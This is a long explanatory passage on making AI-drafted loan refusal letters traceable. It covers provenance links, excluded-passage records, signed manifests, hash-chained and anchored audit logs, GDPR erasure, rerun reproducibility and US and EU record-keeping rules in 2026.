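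The sources, relation and checks explain the figure. The list of supplied documents helps a reviewer catch a different error, the letter's false reason for the refusal. The scoring record is not in the list, so the model had no document showing that a short credit history was the main factor. The reviewer can therefore see that the letter's stated reason needs checking, even though the sentence about the ratio is correct.

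### Who writes the link

Two links can look identical in a database and deserve very different amounts of trust. The invented employment rule shows why. Suppose that section 4 of the policy covers debt and section 5 covers proof of employment:

| Writer of the link | Link for the employment rule | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval software, during the run | The model received section 4 | The section was in the model's input |
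| The language model | The rule comes from section 4 | The model wrote a citation to section 4 |
| Similarity search, after the run | The rule resembles section 5 | The two texts use similar language |

None of these links shows that the lender has such a rule. The retrieval software's link is the most reliable because the software records its actions as they happen, but it covers only what the model received. The model's link is itself a claim that someone has to check. The similarity search's link is a guess, and in this case a misleading one, because an employee who saw section 5 beside the sentence might assume that the section contains the rule.

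Wang and colleagues call links "instrumented" if the running software records them, "declared" if the agent reports them itself, and "inferred" if a person or a model assigns them later. They consider declared links the weakest. A model's statement of its reasoning is also declared, because it is the model's own report and not an observation. Inferred links vary much more in quality, from a guess based on a similarity search to a careful reader's verdict or the result of rerunning the model without a source.

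Each link in a record should therefore have a label showing its origin. Wang and colleagues warn against giving a single accuracy figure for a record that mixes links of different origins. A system might log every retrieved passage correctly but get half of its support links wrong, so an average would misstate the accuracy of both.

They also advise against logging everything in as much detail as possible, because even a log of every token cannot show whether a source influenced the output or supports a claim. For an agent that will be audited, they recommend logging each step and spending the rest of the budget on the ability to rerun cases and a consistent procedure for judging whether sources support claims. This is sound advice for a lender, whose letters are short and whose hardest question is usually why the decision came out as it did.

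Commercial services mostly provide the first two kinds of link. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined four vendors, including AWS, Anthropic and Google. Their customers can log which documents the software retrieved, what text it passed to the model and what the model cited. But the citations come from the model, and none of the vendors offers cryptographic proof of what was in the document collection. A lender that wants such proof has to hash its own documents before it uploads them.

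*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) recommends storing source links as structured data instead of as notes in the text, which a model can fabricate. Software can then look up each source and compare it with the claim. The paper acknowledges that a system could still return a false link in the correct format. Even a correct link doesn't show that the model used the source because, according to *Cited but Unused* (2026), memorised claims and claims taken from a passage look alike once the passage is in the prompt.

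### Passages that were left out

A record can list every source used in a letter and still not show that the system left out something important. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) compares retrieval software to the officials at the Tang court in China who decided which reports reached the emperor first, and so gained power over decisions without needing to falsify anything. Niu proposes giving reviewers a right to audit "negative provenance", a record of the material that the system found but did not use.

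For each important output, the system would save three lists: the passages that entered the model's input, those that the search found but the ranking excluded, and those cut for length. For excluded passages, a few details would be enough instead of the full text, such as the date, the ranking score and a standard code for the reason, for example "redundant", "wrong jurisdiction" or "too old". Niu suggests the same for welfare and fraud systems, where the lists would cover data about a person that the software retrieved but ignored or gave less weight.

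In the loan case, suppose the search passes only the top five policy passages to the model. It ranks the 43% limit first and the exception for savings seventh, so the model doesn't receive the exception. The ordinary record would look correct, but the list of excluded passages would include the exception. If the same passage were missing from hundreds of letters, the lender would know to change its search.

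The lists could become very long. The reference pipeline for the 2025 TREC evaluation keeps 100 passages and could exclude up to 1,900 for a single query. Hardly anyone would read the list for each letter, so the lists are mainly useful for looking for patterns across many letters.

If software removes a passage because its end date has passed, the reason code "too old" records what the software did. A ranking model gives only a score, so a code such as "redundant" would be someone's interpretation of that score. In that case, the lender should record only the score and the cut-off.

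A list of exclusions also can't contain anything the search never found. The most important document missing from the refusal letter is the scoring record. If the software searched only the policy, that record would appear in none of Niu's three lists. A lender can catch this with a checklist of the documents each type of letter requires. The model can also receive a relevant passage and leave it out of the letter. To find those omissions, a reviewer has to compare the letter with the passages the model received.

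Niu has not tested the proposal. The statistics in his paper cover how often AI failures become public in ten countries, so they don't show whether these lists would help a reviewer.

### Keeping the record with the letter

The record is of little use if nobody can find it after the lender sends the letter. The simplest method is to put markers in the text, such as a source label after each sentence. They survive copying and printing, but anyone can alter them. Alternatively, the lender can keep the record in its own database and print a reference number on the letter.

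A third method is a signed manifest. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) specifies these manifests in its open standard for the origin of digital media. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials*, a manifest contains statements about a file, called assertions, and a digital signature that binds them to the file. The assertions can cover the file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. Cameras, editing programs and image generators already produce these manifests.

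According to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a valid signature guarantees that the named party signed the manifest and that nobody has since altered the assertions or the content. A lender could still sign a manifest containing the wrong reason for a refusal, and the signature would be valid. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) therefore goes too far when it describes the signature as assurance that the information in the manifest is accurate.

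Manifests are also easy to lose. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that screenshots, format conversion and most uploads remove them. A missing manifest proves little unless everyone is expected to use them. A lender can require manifests on its own letters and investigate any letter without a valid one.

Plain text is a particular problem because a text file has nowhere to store hidden data. *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026), a discussion paper for the body that maintains Unicode, explains C2PA's solution. Unicode has 256 invisible characters called variation selectors, which normally change how the preceding character looks. A byte has 256 possible values, so each selector can encode one byte of the manifest. The manifest stays with the text when someone copies and pastes it.

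Constable and Hadley object that this use breaks Unicode's rules for variation selectors, even though the characters are valid. It is also bulky, since a 5,000-byte manifest would add 5,000 invisible characters, probably more than the visible text of a short letter. According to the documentation of *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a software library for the method, C2PA's specification recommends the method only where no other way of embedding is feasible. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* lists the two alternatives in version 2.4 of the standard: web pages can carry the manifest or a link to it in their code, and other structured text files can carry either in a comment block.

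| Method | Copying the whole text | Copying one sentence | Printing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source label after each sentence | Survives | Survives if the label is included | Survives |
| Record in a database, with a printed number | Survives if the number is included | Usually lost | Survives |
| Manifest in the file's metadata | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Manifest in invisible characters | Usually survives | Usually lost | Lost |

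A sentence copied from the text usually loses the invisible manifest because the software places the manifest at the end of the text. Programs that strip unusual characters will also remove it.

Applicants often receive refusal letters on paper or as a PDF, and may photograph them or quote them in an email. For these letters, the most practical choice is a signed record in a database, with its reference number printed on the letter. This fits the C2PA standard, which allows manifests to be stored apart from the file and suggests doing so for formats that cannot hold them. The lender's database then holds the only copy of the record, so it needs protection against later changes.

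### No common format

Lenders that want to keep such records have to design most of the format themselves. In their 2026 review, Chaturvedi and colleagues rate retrieval and logging as mature controls but describe output-level provenance as "emerging, with no standardised schema". Their term covers a record of the model version, prompt, retrieved documents, configuration and uncertainty for each output. Wang and colleagues also list a unified format among the open problems. None of the 26 benchmarks and datasets in their survey tests the full chain from source to final action.

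Each existing standard covers part of what is needed. PROV has terms for how a claim was produced but none for whether a source supports it. C2PA specifies how to package and sign statements about a file, and has been extended to text, but a lender would still have to decide how to describe the link between a sentence and a line in a credit report. Two lenders could therefore keep equally thorough records in different formats, so that no single program could read both and a regulator would have to learn each format.

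PROV is still a reasonable base, because W3C designed it to exchange records between systems and it lets users add their own fields. A lender could use PROV's terms for sources, versions, activities and people, and add fields for support, exclusions and the origin of each link. It would then have to publish definitions of those fields, because "supported" could mean that an employee read the passage or only that a similarity score was above 0.8.

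## Audit logs: keeping records that cannot be altered unnoticed

A provenance record links one claim in the finished letter to its sources. An audit log records, in time order, everything that happened to the letter, including drafts the software rejected, failed checks and the decisions of the people who approved its release.

The order of events can matter as much as the events themselves. Suppose a manager approved the letter at 10:29 and an employee corrected the applicant's debt ratio from 52% to 47% at 10:31. The final letter has the right figure and an approval, but the manager approved the version with the wrong figure. Discarded drafts can matter too. If the first draft gave late payments as the reason for the refusal and the second gave the debt ratio, the model was probably guessing at the reason, but a reviewer who saw only the final draft would not know that.

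### Events worth logging

For the refusal letter, the lender could log these events:

| Event | What the entry records |
|---|---|
| Request | The application number, the decision and the scoring record |
| Retrieval | The documents and versions that the software supplied to the model |
| Draft | The model version, the prompt and the full text |
| Check | The rule, the checker's version and the result, including failures |
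| Retry | The error message sent to the model, and the new draft |
| Referral | The question for an employee, such as whether the savings exception applies |
| Edit | The old wording, the new wording and the employee |
| Override | The failed check that an employee set aside, with the reason |
| Approval | The approver and the exact version approved |
| Dispatch | The hash of the letter sent, the time and the address used |

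*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a logging library that links every event to the earlier events it depended on, so a reviewer can work back from a conclusion to the evidence. The links are useful because retries create branches, and a plain sequence of entries does not capture legitimate branching in a conversation with a language model (*VCT*, 2026). The lender can keep its events in chronological order and use links to show which draft each check or edit concerned.

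*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) records the action a model proposed separately from the action the software carried out. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because the form of that reasoning varies between models and some providers may forbid customers to log it.

Named fields also make a log easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a failure in a synthetic log and looked for the safety rule that had evaluated it. A text search of a plain log returned 79 entries, one of which was relevant, while a search of the structured log returned only the relevant entry. The researchers wrote the queries themselves, so real investigators might see a smaller difference.

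### Hash chains

A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. Each entry's hash covers the new record and the hash of the entry before it. If $r_i$ is the record in entry $i$ and $H$ is a hash function such as SHA-256, then

$$h_i=H(h_{i-1}\parallel r_i)$$

The symbol $\parallel$ means joining two pieces of data end to end, and $h_0$ is a fixed starting value. Suppose someone at the lender wants to hide a failed check and changes "failed" to "passed" in the first of three entries. The hashes here are invented and shortened:

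| Entry | Original record | Stored hash | Hash recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ratio check on draft 1: failed | 3fa1 | c7e0 |
| 2 | Employee 219 changes 52% to 47% | 91bd | 5d28 |
| 3 | Manager approves version 2 | e406 | 0b9f |

An auditor who recomputes the first hash gets c7e0 instead of 3fa1. If the person also replaces the stored 3fa1 with c7e0, the first entry looks correct, but the second entry's hash no longer matches because it covers the first hash. To hide the change, the person has to replace all three hashes.

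The end of the chain has less protection. Bindschaedler and colleagues edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. Their chain revealed the changes at nine positions but not at the last entry, because there is no later entry to check it against. Storing each entry's own hash, as in the table, would reveal a careless edit to the last entry but not its deletion, because the table's first two entries form a valid chain by themselves.

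Nakrani tested 2,000 random edits, deletions, insertions and changes of order, and the library detected all of them. As Nakrani acknowledges, this follows from the design, so the test only confirms that the code works. The library cannot detect a change if the person who made it also recomputes the later hashes.

In 1999 Schneier and Kelsey combined a hash chain with secret keys that change as the log grows, according to *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026). An intruder who breaks in later finds only the current key and cannot forge earlier entries. But a lender could keep the old keys and use them to rewrite its own log.

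### Merkle trees

Checking a hash chain means going through it entry by entry. A Merkle tree lets the lender prove that one entry is in the log without producing the others. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* illustrates the method with four records. Software hashes each record, giving $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. It then hashes them in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains:

$$p=H(a\parallel b),\qquad q=H(c\parallel d),\qquad \text{root}=H(p\parallel q)$$

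A change to any record changes the root. To prove that the third record is in the log, the lender supplies the record along with $d$ and $p$. The auditor computes $c$ from the record, then $q$, then the root, and compares the result with a root the auditor already trusts.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Since $2^{20}$ is 1,048,576, a proof for one of a million records needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. The lender could use such a proof to show the applicant that an entry about her letter is in its log without revealing anyone else's records.

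Such a proof covers only a single entry. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* also requires the organisation keeping the log to prove that its present contents are consistent with what auditors saw earlier. In its description of these logs, Google expects any user to check single entries but leaves full audits, which require the whole dataset, to a few dedicated auditors.

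Bindschaedler and colleagues combine the two structures by building a tree from every 100 events and linking the roots in a second chain. This caught the changes to the last entry that the simple chain had missed. But the test used 10,000 entries, an exact multiple of 100, so every entry belonged to a finished tree. In daily use, the newest entries would lack this protection until the next tree was built.

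### Lodging a hash with an outsider

An operator who controls the whole log can change an old entry, recompute every later hash and every root, and present a log that passes all these checks. Modern computers could do this for a lender's log in minutes. The new log is only guaranteed to have different hashes, so someone outside the lender needs a copy of the old ones to detect the change.

In anchoring, the lender sends the latest hash to an outside party every hour or every day. If the lender later rewrites an entry from before that time, its log will no longer produce the hash that the outside party holds. Anchoring also exposes a lender that keeps two logs and shows a different one to each auditor. Each log is valid by itself. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, comparing the second log with the anchored roots revealed it every time, whereas neither the chain nor the trees did.

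The copy must be kept where the lender cannot alter it. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) describes software that stores its log's length and latest hash in a separate file. This can reveal that someone has cut off the end of the log, but the file is on the same machine, and the paper states that it does not replace a remote anchor.

The outside party could be a timestamping service, a public log run by another organisation, or a blockchain, a shared record that many computers hold and extend under common rules. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that only a public blockchain works when the two sides have not agreed in advance whom to trust. For records that an organisation checks only internally, they consider a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient. A refusal letter falls between these cases. The applicant has no say in which service the lender uses, but she would probably accept one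 that her regulator had approved, so a blockchain seems unnecessary. The lender could also print the latest hash on every letter it sends, so that thousands of recipients would hold copies.

Entries made since the last anchor can still be rewritten. Anchoring more often shortens this period but costs more if the outside party charges a fee.

### False and missing entries

A chain or tree cannot show that an entry was false when the software wrote it. If the software logs "scoring record supplied to the model" when it supplied only the application, the hash will protect the false statement just as it would a true one. After an intruder takes control of the logging machine, nobody can trust its new entries, but anchored entries from before the break-in remain reliable.

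Missing entries are at least as serious. An employee might copy the draft into a word processor, change the reason for refusal and post the letter. The log would contain no trace of the edit but would still pass every check. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their recorder guarantees the integrity of the events it receives but does not guarantee that it receives all of them. They suggest running the software that controls the agent's tools on special hardware that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. They have not built this, and it would not prevent employees from editing letters outside the system.

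A lender can catch some gaps by comparing the log with records from another system. The number of refusal letters the print room posted should equal the number of dispatch entries, and the hash of each posted file should match the hash in the log.

### An audit trail for the whole system

Some questions about the applicant's letter, such as who approved the model that wrote it, concern events long before she applied. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a log that covers a model's whole life, from the choice of a base model to incidents after release. In one of its scenarios, a bank's mortgage chatbot steers a customer to an unsuitable product. The bank has to find out which model version and prompt were in use that day and who had authorised them, but these facts are scattered across configuration files, tickets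 and emails.

The architecture has three layers. In the capture layer, small pieces of code called emitters send an event whenever someone trains, tests, deploys or reconfigures a model. People also enter their own decisions as events. These can be approvals, risk waivers that permit a departure from the normal controls, or attestations, which are signed statements, for example that a test was complete. The storage layer appends each event to a hash-chained log. The use layer lets auditors verify the chain, filter it by model or date, and export part of it.

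All events share a core set of fields, and each sector can add rules. For instance, a rule for high-risk systems might require an approval event before any deployment event. Software could then find unapproved deployments without anyone reading the log.

| Part of the design | Status |
|---|---|
| Emitters for training, datasets and live requests | Built |
| Command-line tool for approvals, waivers and attestations | Built |
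| SHA-256 hash chain and a program that verifies it | Built |
| Digital signatures for each writer | Proposed |
| Outside anchoring, or a shared ledger run by a neutral party | Proposed |
| Sector rules | Proposed |
| Encryption and access control | Left to the organisation using it |

Ojewale and colleagues' working library is a demonstration, and they describe its overhead as modest without giving measurements. They also expect verification to show that nobody has shortened the log, but their program only replays the chain, so it would accept a log that had lost its last entries. They caution that the trail can establish that a prompt changed on Monday and complaints rose on Tuesday, but not that the change caused the rise.

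A lender needs both this log and a log for each letter. If each letter's log includes the deployed system's identifier, a reviewer can trace the applicant's draft to the approval of the model that produced it.

### A hospital ledger

Alu and Oluwadare propose a similar log for AI that advises doctors. Each entry would contain the time, the user, the question, hashes of the patient data the system accessed, the identifiers of the retrieved documents, the passages and steps behind each claim, and the answer's identifier. The hospital would keep the entries and clinical data in its own storage and put only a hash of each entry on a permissioned ledger, a blockchain that only authorised institutions can join.

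This ledger provides outside anchoring if other hospitals or a regulator hold copies, because one hospital then can't replace a hash unnoticed. If a single hospital runs every computer in the network, the ledger gives little more protection than the hospital's own database.

Alu and Oluwadare have no prototype and illustrate the design with an invented emergency patient who may have sepsis. They assume the ledger will respond in less than a second, and their planned first study would measure the delay.

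### Time and storage

Other projects have measured the cost of logging, and it is small:

| System | Time to record | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| AuditWeave | 22 microseconds per event | Not reported |
| Agent Flight Recorder | 48 microseconds per event | 512 bytes per event |
| CascadeLedger | 410 microseconds per request | 1,542 bytes per request |

The first figure is an average in the best of several runs, and the other two are medians. *CascadeLedger* (2026) describes an auditing system for requests that pass through several language models. Each request produced about four events. Nakrani also found that verifying a chain of 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds. The tests ran on different machines, so the figures are too rough to rank the systems, but they are tiny compared with the seconds a model may need to write a letter.

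Suppose a lender sends 100,000 refusal letters a year and each produces 12 log entries. At Agent Flight Recorder's rates, recording all 1.2 million entries would take about a minute of computing time and 0.6 gigabytes of storage. The prompts and documents behind the entries would need far more space.

The cost of anchoring depends on where the hash is stored. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the work needed to anchor a root on a test network and multiplied it by assumed fees. One anchor for every 100 events would cost the lender about $28 a year on a cheap network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, and about $83,000 on Ethereum itself. One anchor a day on Ethereum would cost about $2,500 a year. Fees fluctuate, so these are order-of-magnitude estimates.

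### Personal data in a permanent log

A log that nobody can change conflicts with the GDPR, which requires organisations to keep no more personal data than they need, correct errors in it, and delete it once they no longer need it. In July, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, applied these duties to blockchains in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). The guidelines do not accept technical impossibility as an excuse for failing to meet these duties. They only partly cover blockchains that one organisation runs for itself, but the EDPB suggests that the same safeguards could help there.

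Corrections are easier to handle, because the EDPB accepts that in some cases a later entry can cancel an earlier one, even though the earlier one stays visible. The lender's log should work this way anyway, since the mistaken count of three late payments is part of the letter's history.

Erasure is harder because removing an old entry breaks the chain. The lender can avoid this by keeping the application, prompts and drafts in an ordinary database and putting only their hashes in the log. It can then delete the documents when the legal retention period ends, and the chain can still be verified. Ojewale and colleagues likewise recommend logging descriptions of events rather than raw text, and recording who looks at the log.

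But hashing does not make personal data anonymous if someone can guess the original. Suppose the log contains a plain SHA-256 hash of the applicant's monthly income, 5,000. An ordinary computer can hash every whole number up to 100,000 in about a second and find the one that matches. The hospital design may have this weakness, because a blood pressure reading has only a few hundred plausible values. It would also log the doctor's question, apparently unhashed, and in the worked example the question mentions the patient's suspected sepsis. Staff at the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, have warned companies not to call hashed data, such as hashed phone numbers, anonymous. The size of an entry can also hint at its contents. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) notes that a large record may indicate a medical image or a long clinical note.

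To prevent anyone from guessing the data behind a hash, the lender joins a long random number, called a salt, to the data before hashing it, and stores the salt outside the log. Once the lender deletes both the data and the salt, nobody should be able to link the remaining hash to the applicant, unless the salt has leaked or the hash function has been broken. Until both are deleted, the EDPB regards the salted hash as personal data. Its advice on putting such hashes on a blockchain is not entirely consistent. In one passage it accepts hashes made with a secret key as proof that a document existed, but in a later one it advises against recording hashed personal data there at all. Sending the outside party only the root of a tree of salted hashes reduces the problem, because the root reveals nothing useful about any one applicant.

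The lender can also encrypt the data and later delete the key. The EDPB cautions that encrypted data is still personal data, and that someone may eventually break the encryption if the record is kept indefinitely. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculate a key for each batch of events from a master secret, and a key for each event from its batch key. The lender can then give an auditor the keys to particular events without revealing the others. But deleting one event's key erases nothing, because the lender can recalculate it from the batch key. They recommend destroying the batch key instead, but by their own formula the lender could recalculate that from the master secret. A separate random key for each applicant would be simpler, since the lender could delete that key without affecting anyone else's records.

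Agent Flight Recorder keeps a hash of the unencrypted content in its permanent record, so someone could still guess short entries after the encryption key was gone. The lender should add a salt to the content before hashing it and encrypt the salt with the same key.

Under the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another that has no realistic way to identify anyone from it. A timestamping service that receives only a root hash might therefore hold anonymous data, even if the hash is personal data for the lender. If the service processes the hash on the lender's behalf, however, the hash has the same status for both.

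After the lender deletes the applicant's documents and key, the log still shows that 12 events took place and in what order, but not why she was refused. The lender therefore has to set the deletion date late enough for her to complain and for a court or regulator to finish examining the case.

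## Auditability: whether an outsider can reconstruct and challenge a decision

Even an intact log behind the refusal letter may not help the applicant. She may have no right to see it, or nobody may have compared it with the scoring record. An examiner may notice that the letter's reason is false but be unable to make the lender correct it. Auditability therefore depends on the records, the rules on who may see them, the standard for judging them, and the people who can change the outcome.

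Whether a decision can be audited also depends on which outsider is asking. An outsider is anyone who took no part in the decision and does not answer to the people who did, such as the applicant, a regulator's examiner or a judge. The same loan decision may be auditable for the examiner, who can demand the lender's files, but not for the applicant, who has only the decision letter.

### Logging, explainability and reproducibility

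Logging produces only some of the records an audit needs. A lender can log every event accurately and still fail an audit if it doesn't store the factors behind a score, or if it deletes the log before anyone complains.

Explainability means that someone can say why an output came about. The refusal letter gives a clear and specific explanation, but the explanation is wrong, so an outsider needs some way to test it.

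Reproducibility means that the same inputs give the same result. A scoring model that adds up its points incorrectly will give the same wrong score every time. Nobody can rerun a hearing before a three-person panel, but a court can review the panel's decision from the evidence, the minutes and the written reasons.

### Three tests

An outsider can reconstruct a decision if the lender's records alone are enough to establish what happened. For the refusal letter, the outsider needs the application, the score with the points for each factor, the policy in force, every draft and edit, and the version posted. A lender can test this by giving the file to an employee from another department and asking them who decided what, and when.

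A check is independent if the outsider can compare the decision with a standard that doesn't come from the system under examination. Asking the language model whether its letter was accurate therefore doesn't count. The outsider can confirm the corrected debt ratio of 47% by arithmetic, and can check the reason given in the letter with the method in Regulation B's commentary. Suppose the applicant scored 12 points for credit history, where applicants at the pass mark average 30, and 18 points for her debt ratio, where they average 22. She fell short by 18 points on credit history and by 4 on the ratio, so the letter names the wrong principal reason.

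An audit meets the test of remedy if its findings can lead to a correction. Here the lender would send a new notice that names the short credit history. The refusal might stand, since Regulation B entitles the applicant to accurate reasons but not to a loan. A benefit claimant often has more at stake in an audit, because a hearing officer can restore the payments. A late correction is less useful, because the applicant may already have spent a year reducing her debts in response to the false reason.

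| Test | The applicant, with only the letter | An examiner, with the lender's records |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Cannot see the score, drafts or edits | Can follow the case from application to posted letter |
| Independent check | Can recalculate the ratio from her own papers, but cannot check the reason | Can compare the reason with the scored factors |
| Remedy | Can complain, reapply or sue | Can press the lender to correct this letter and similar ones |

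### Why a rerun may give a different answer

Giving the model the same input is an obvious way to reconstruct the letter, but the new text may differ for several reasons.

One source of variation between runs is sampling. Unless the temperature is 0, the software picks some tokens at random. If the most probable token at each step of a 200-token letter has a probability of 99%, the chance that a run picks that token every time is only $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%. Storing the seed, the number that starts the random choices, removes this variation if the provider lets customers set it.

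A model can give different outputs for the same input even at temperature 0, because computers round numbers, which makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 100.4 to 100, so adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100. But if it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits but add far more numbers, and different chips may add them in different orders.

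Even on the same chip, a model may give different outputs for the same input depending on how busy the service is. Providers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the software adds numbers, which slightly changes the results. These tiny differences matter only where two tokens are almost equally probable, but once the model has written a different token, everything after it depends on that token. A lender that runs its own model can use software that adds in a fixed order, though it runs more slowly. A customer of a commercial service usually can't control the order.

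The model may also have changed. Simpson and colleagues found that one model's answers to the same test shifted within a month while its name stayed the same. Providers eventually retire their models, often within a year or two of release, and then nobody outside the company can run them. A lender can avoid this by archiving the files of an open-weight model, but a faithful rerun still requires the old system prompt and document collection.

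### Replay and the stored original

| Question | Stored original | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| What did the model write, and what did the lender send? | Yes, if the record is complete and nobody has altered it | No |
| Would the model write it again? | No | Yes, for the version that is now running |
| Did a particular fact influence the output? | No | Often, by removing or changing the fact |
| Was the stated reason the real one? | Only with the scoring record | Only with the scoring record |

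The stored text is better evidence of what the model originally wrote than a rerun is. If the stored draft gives a ratio of 52% and a rerun gives 47%, the rerun does not show that the original draft said 47% or that someone invented the stored draft. Even if the wrong figure of 52% appears in none of 100 reruns, the model's true rate of writing it could still be as high as about 3%, and a lender that sends 100,000 letters a year would expect many events that rare.

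Replay can show how a system behaves, including whether a branch employee's note influenced refusals. The stored letters cannot show this, because each records only one version of events. A lender therefore needs to store the originals and remain able to rerun them for as long as it can.

Scoring models are usually much easier to rerun than language models. An archived conventional scoring model should return the same score when rerun with the same inputs and software, apart from tiny rounding differences. In the invented case, the scoring model made the decision, so the lender can preserve the more important half of the process fairly easily.

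### A liver-disease system whose text results could not be checked

*HepDecide* (Tokatlı, 2026) describes a prototype that helps doctors decide which patients to refer to a liver specialist. Statistical models estimate the risks, SHAP ranks the factors behind each estimate, and a language model writes a report using passages from clinical guidelines. The original submission gave accuracy figures for three statistical models and measures of the generated text's quality. Before revising the paper, Tokatlı checked the archived files to find out what each figure was based on.

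The accuracy figures are areas under the ROC curve, which measure how well a model ranks patients by risk. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Original result | What survived | What the audit established |
|---|---|---|
| One-year survival with liver cancer: 0.92 | The model, and the table needed to rebuild the test set | A rerun gives 0.924, but the test was flawed |
| Inflammation in fatty liver disease: 0.90 | A model and a figure of the results | Nobody can recalculate it, because the identities of the 21 test patients are lost |
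| Cirrhosis: 0.98 | The output of the training run | The run did report 0.979, but the patients' individual predictions are lost |
| Quality of the generated text | The training texts and the training log | Nothing about quality, so Tokatlı withdrew the results |

The rerun gave almost exactly the original liver-cancer figure, but that figure was probably too high. During development, records were added to balance the cancer data before it was split into training and test sets, so copies of the same patient's record may be in both. Only the surviving table and code revealed this problem.

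Three liver specialists rated the generated reports without knowing their origin, and software also scored the text. Tokatlı did not keep the answers, the specialists' ratings or the scores for individual queries. The surviving files don't show which retrieval settings the evaluation used. An earlier configuration gave the language model six passages, but the released code supplies two. Running the present system would therefore produce new reports, possibly under different settings from those evaluated, and the specialists would have to rate them again.

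Tokatlı also compared the archived code with standard formulas. For one set of blood results, a common index of liver scarring should have been 0.5, but the archived code returned 500 because of an error in the platelet units. Rerunning the code would have given 500 again, so finding the error required an independent formula.

A new analysis with stricter separation of training and test data gave 0.76 for cancer survival, 0.67 for inflammation and 0.81 for cirrhosis. The lower figures can't be attributed to any one flaw, because the patients, methods and model selection also changed. For cirrhosis, a simple index based on age and three blood results scored 0.92 on the same patients, but only five of them had cirrhosis, so the ranking is uncertain.

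The system's design includes an unalterable log of every prediction request, but the study did not verify that it works. Even a working log would not have recorded the specialists' ratings. A lender that tells its regulator that 99% of its letters are accurate needs to keep the letters it tested, the verdict on each one and the settings used, as well as its daily log.

### Record-keeping law in December 2026

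#### United States

For consumer loans, the main binding rule on record-keeping is Section 1002.12 of Regulation B, which predates language models. For 25 months after notifying an applicant of its decision, a lender must keep the application, the information used to evaluate it and the notice stating the lender's reasons. The rule does not mention prompts, model versions or rejected drafts. An applicant generally has five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so a lender may lawfully destroy the file while she can still sue, unless an investigation or lawsuit has already begun.

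Federal guidance on banks' models has become looser. From 2011, it called for documentation detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it works and what its limits are. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which states only that adequate documentation "helps to support" good management. The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, though the agencies can still act against violations of law. They expect it to be relevant mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

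A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical or economic theory behind it. At a large bank set up like the invented lender, it would therefore cover the scoring model but not the language model that wrote the letter or the software that checked the debt ratio. The bank is supposed to choose suitable controls for those two itself. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) described the agencies' plan to request information on generative and agentic AI.

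One of the three agencies has since addressed the gap for its own examiners. On 4 November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published the framework *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following an executive order, the framework uses "super intelligence" for what US law calls artificial intelligence. It applies mainly to generative AI and agents, and "Documentation & Auditability" is one of its sixteen components. The OCC (2026) suggests classifying a system by the consequences of failure rather than by its technical sophistication. That would rank a simple program that writes to refused applicants above an advanced one that drafts internal memos.

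The framework creates no new requirements for banks, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes, but it does indicate what examiners may ask. Regulators had already begun to ask about AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have their own list of questions and documents.

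Securities firms have stricter record-keeping duties, but again none were written for AI. Brokers must keep business communications for at least three years, in a form that prevents changes or preserves a full history of them. Lawyers and compliance staff quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026) said that existing duties generally apply whether a person or an AI system did the work. Although a technology firm convened their panel, their reading seems natural because the rules cover records regardless of who or what produced them.

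#### European Union

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system" (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must help to identify risks and major changes, and to monitor the system after its release and while it operates, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*. For most systems, the Act lets the provider (the company that develops the system or has it developed) choose which events to log.

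Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the systems. (*Record-Keeping*, draft compliance notes from the company BAUER GROUP, gives the same minimum for deployers.) Banks have to keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires, so their period may be longer. If an organisation keeps logs only for the minimum period, the relevant log could be gone when an applicant complains a year after the decision.

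The postponement that delays Article 86 also delays these duties. They begin on 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

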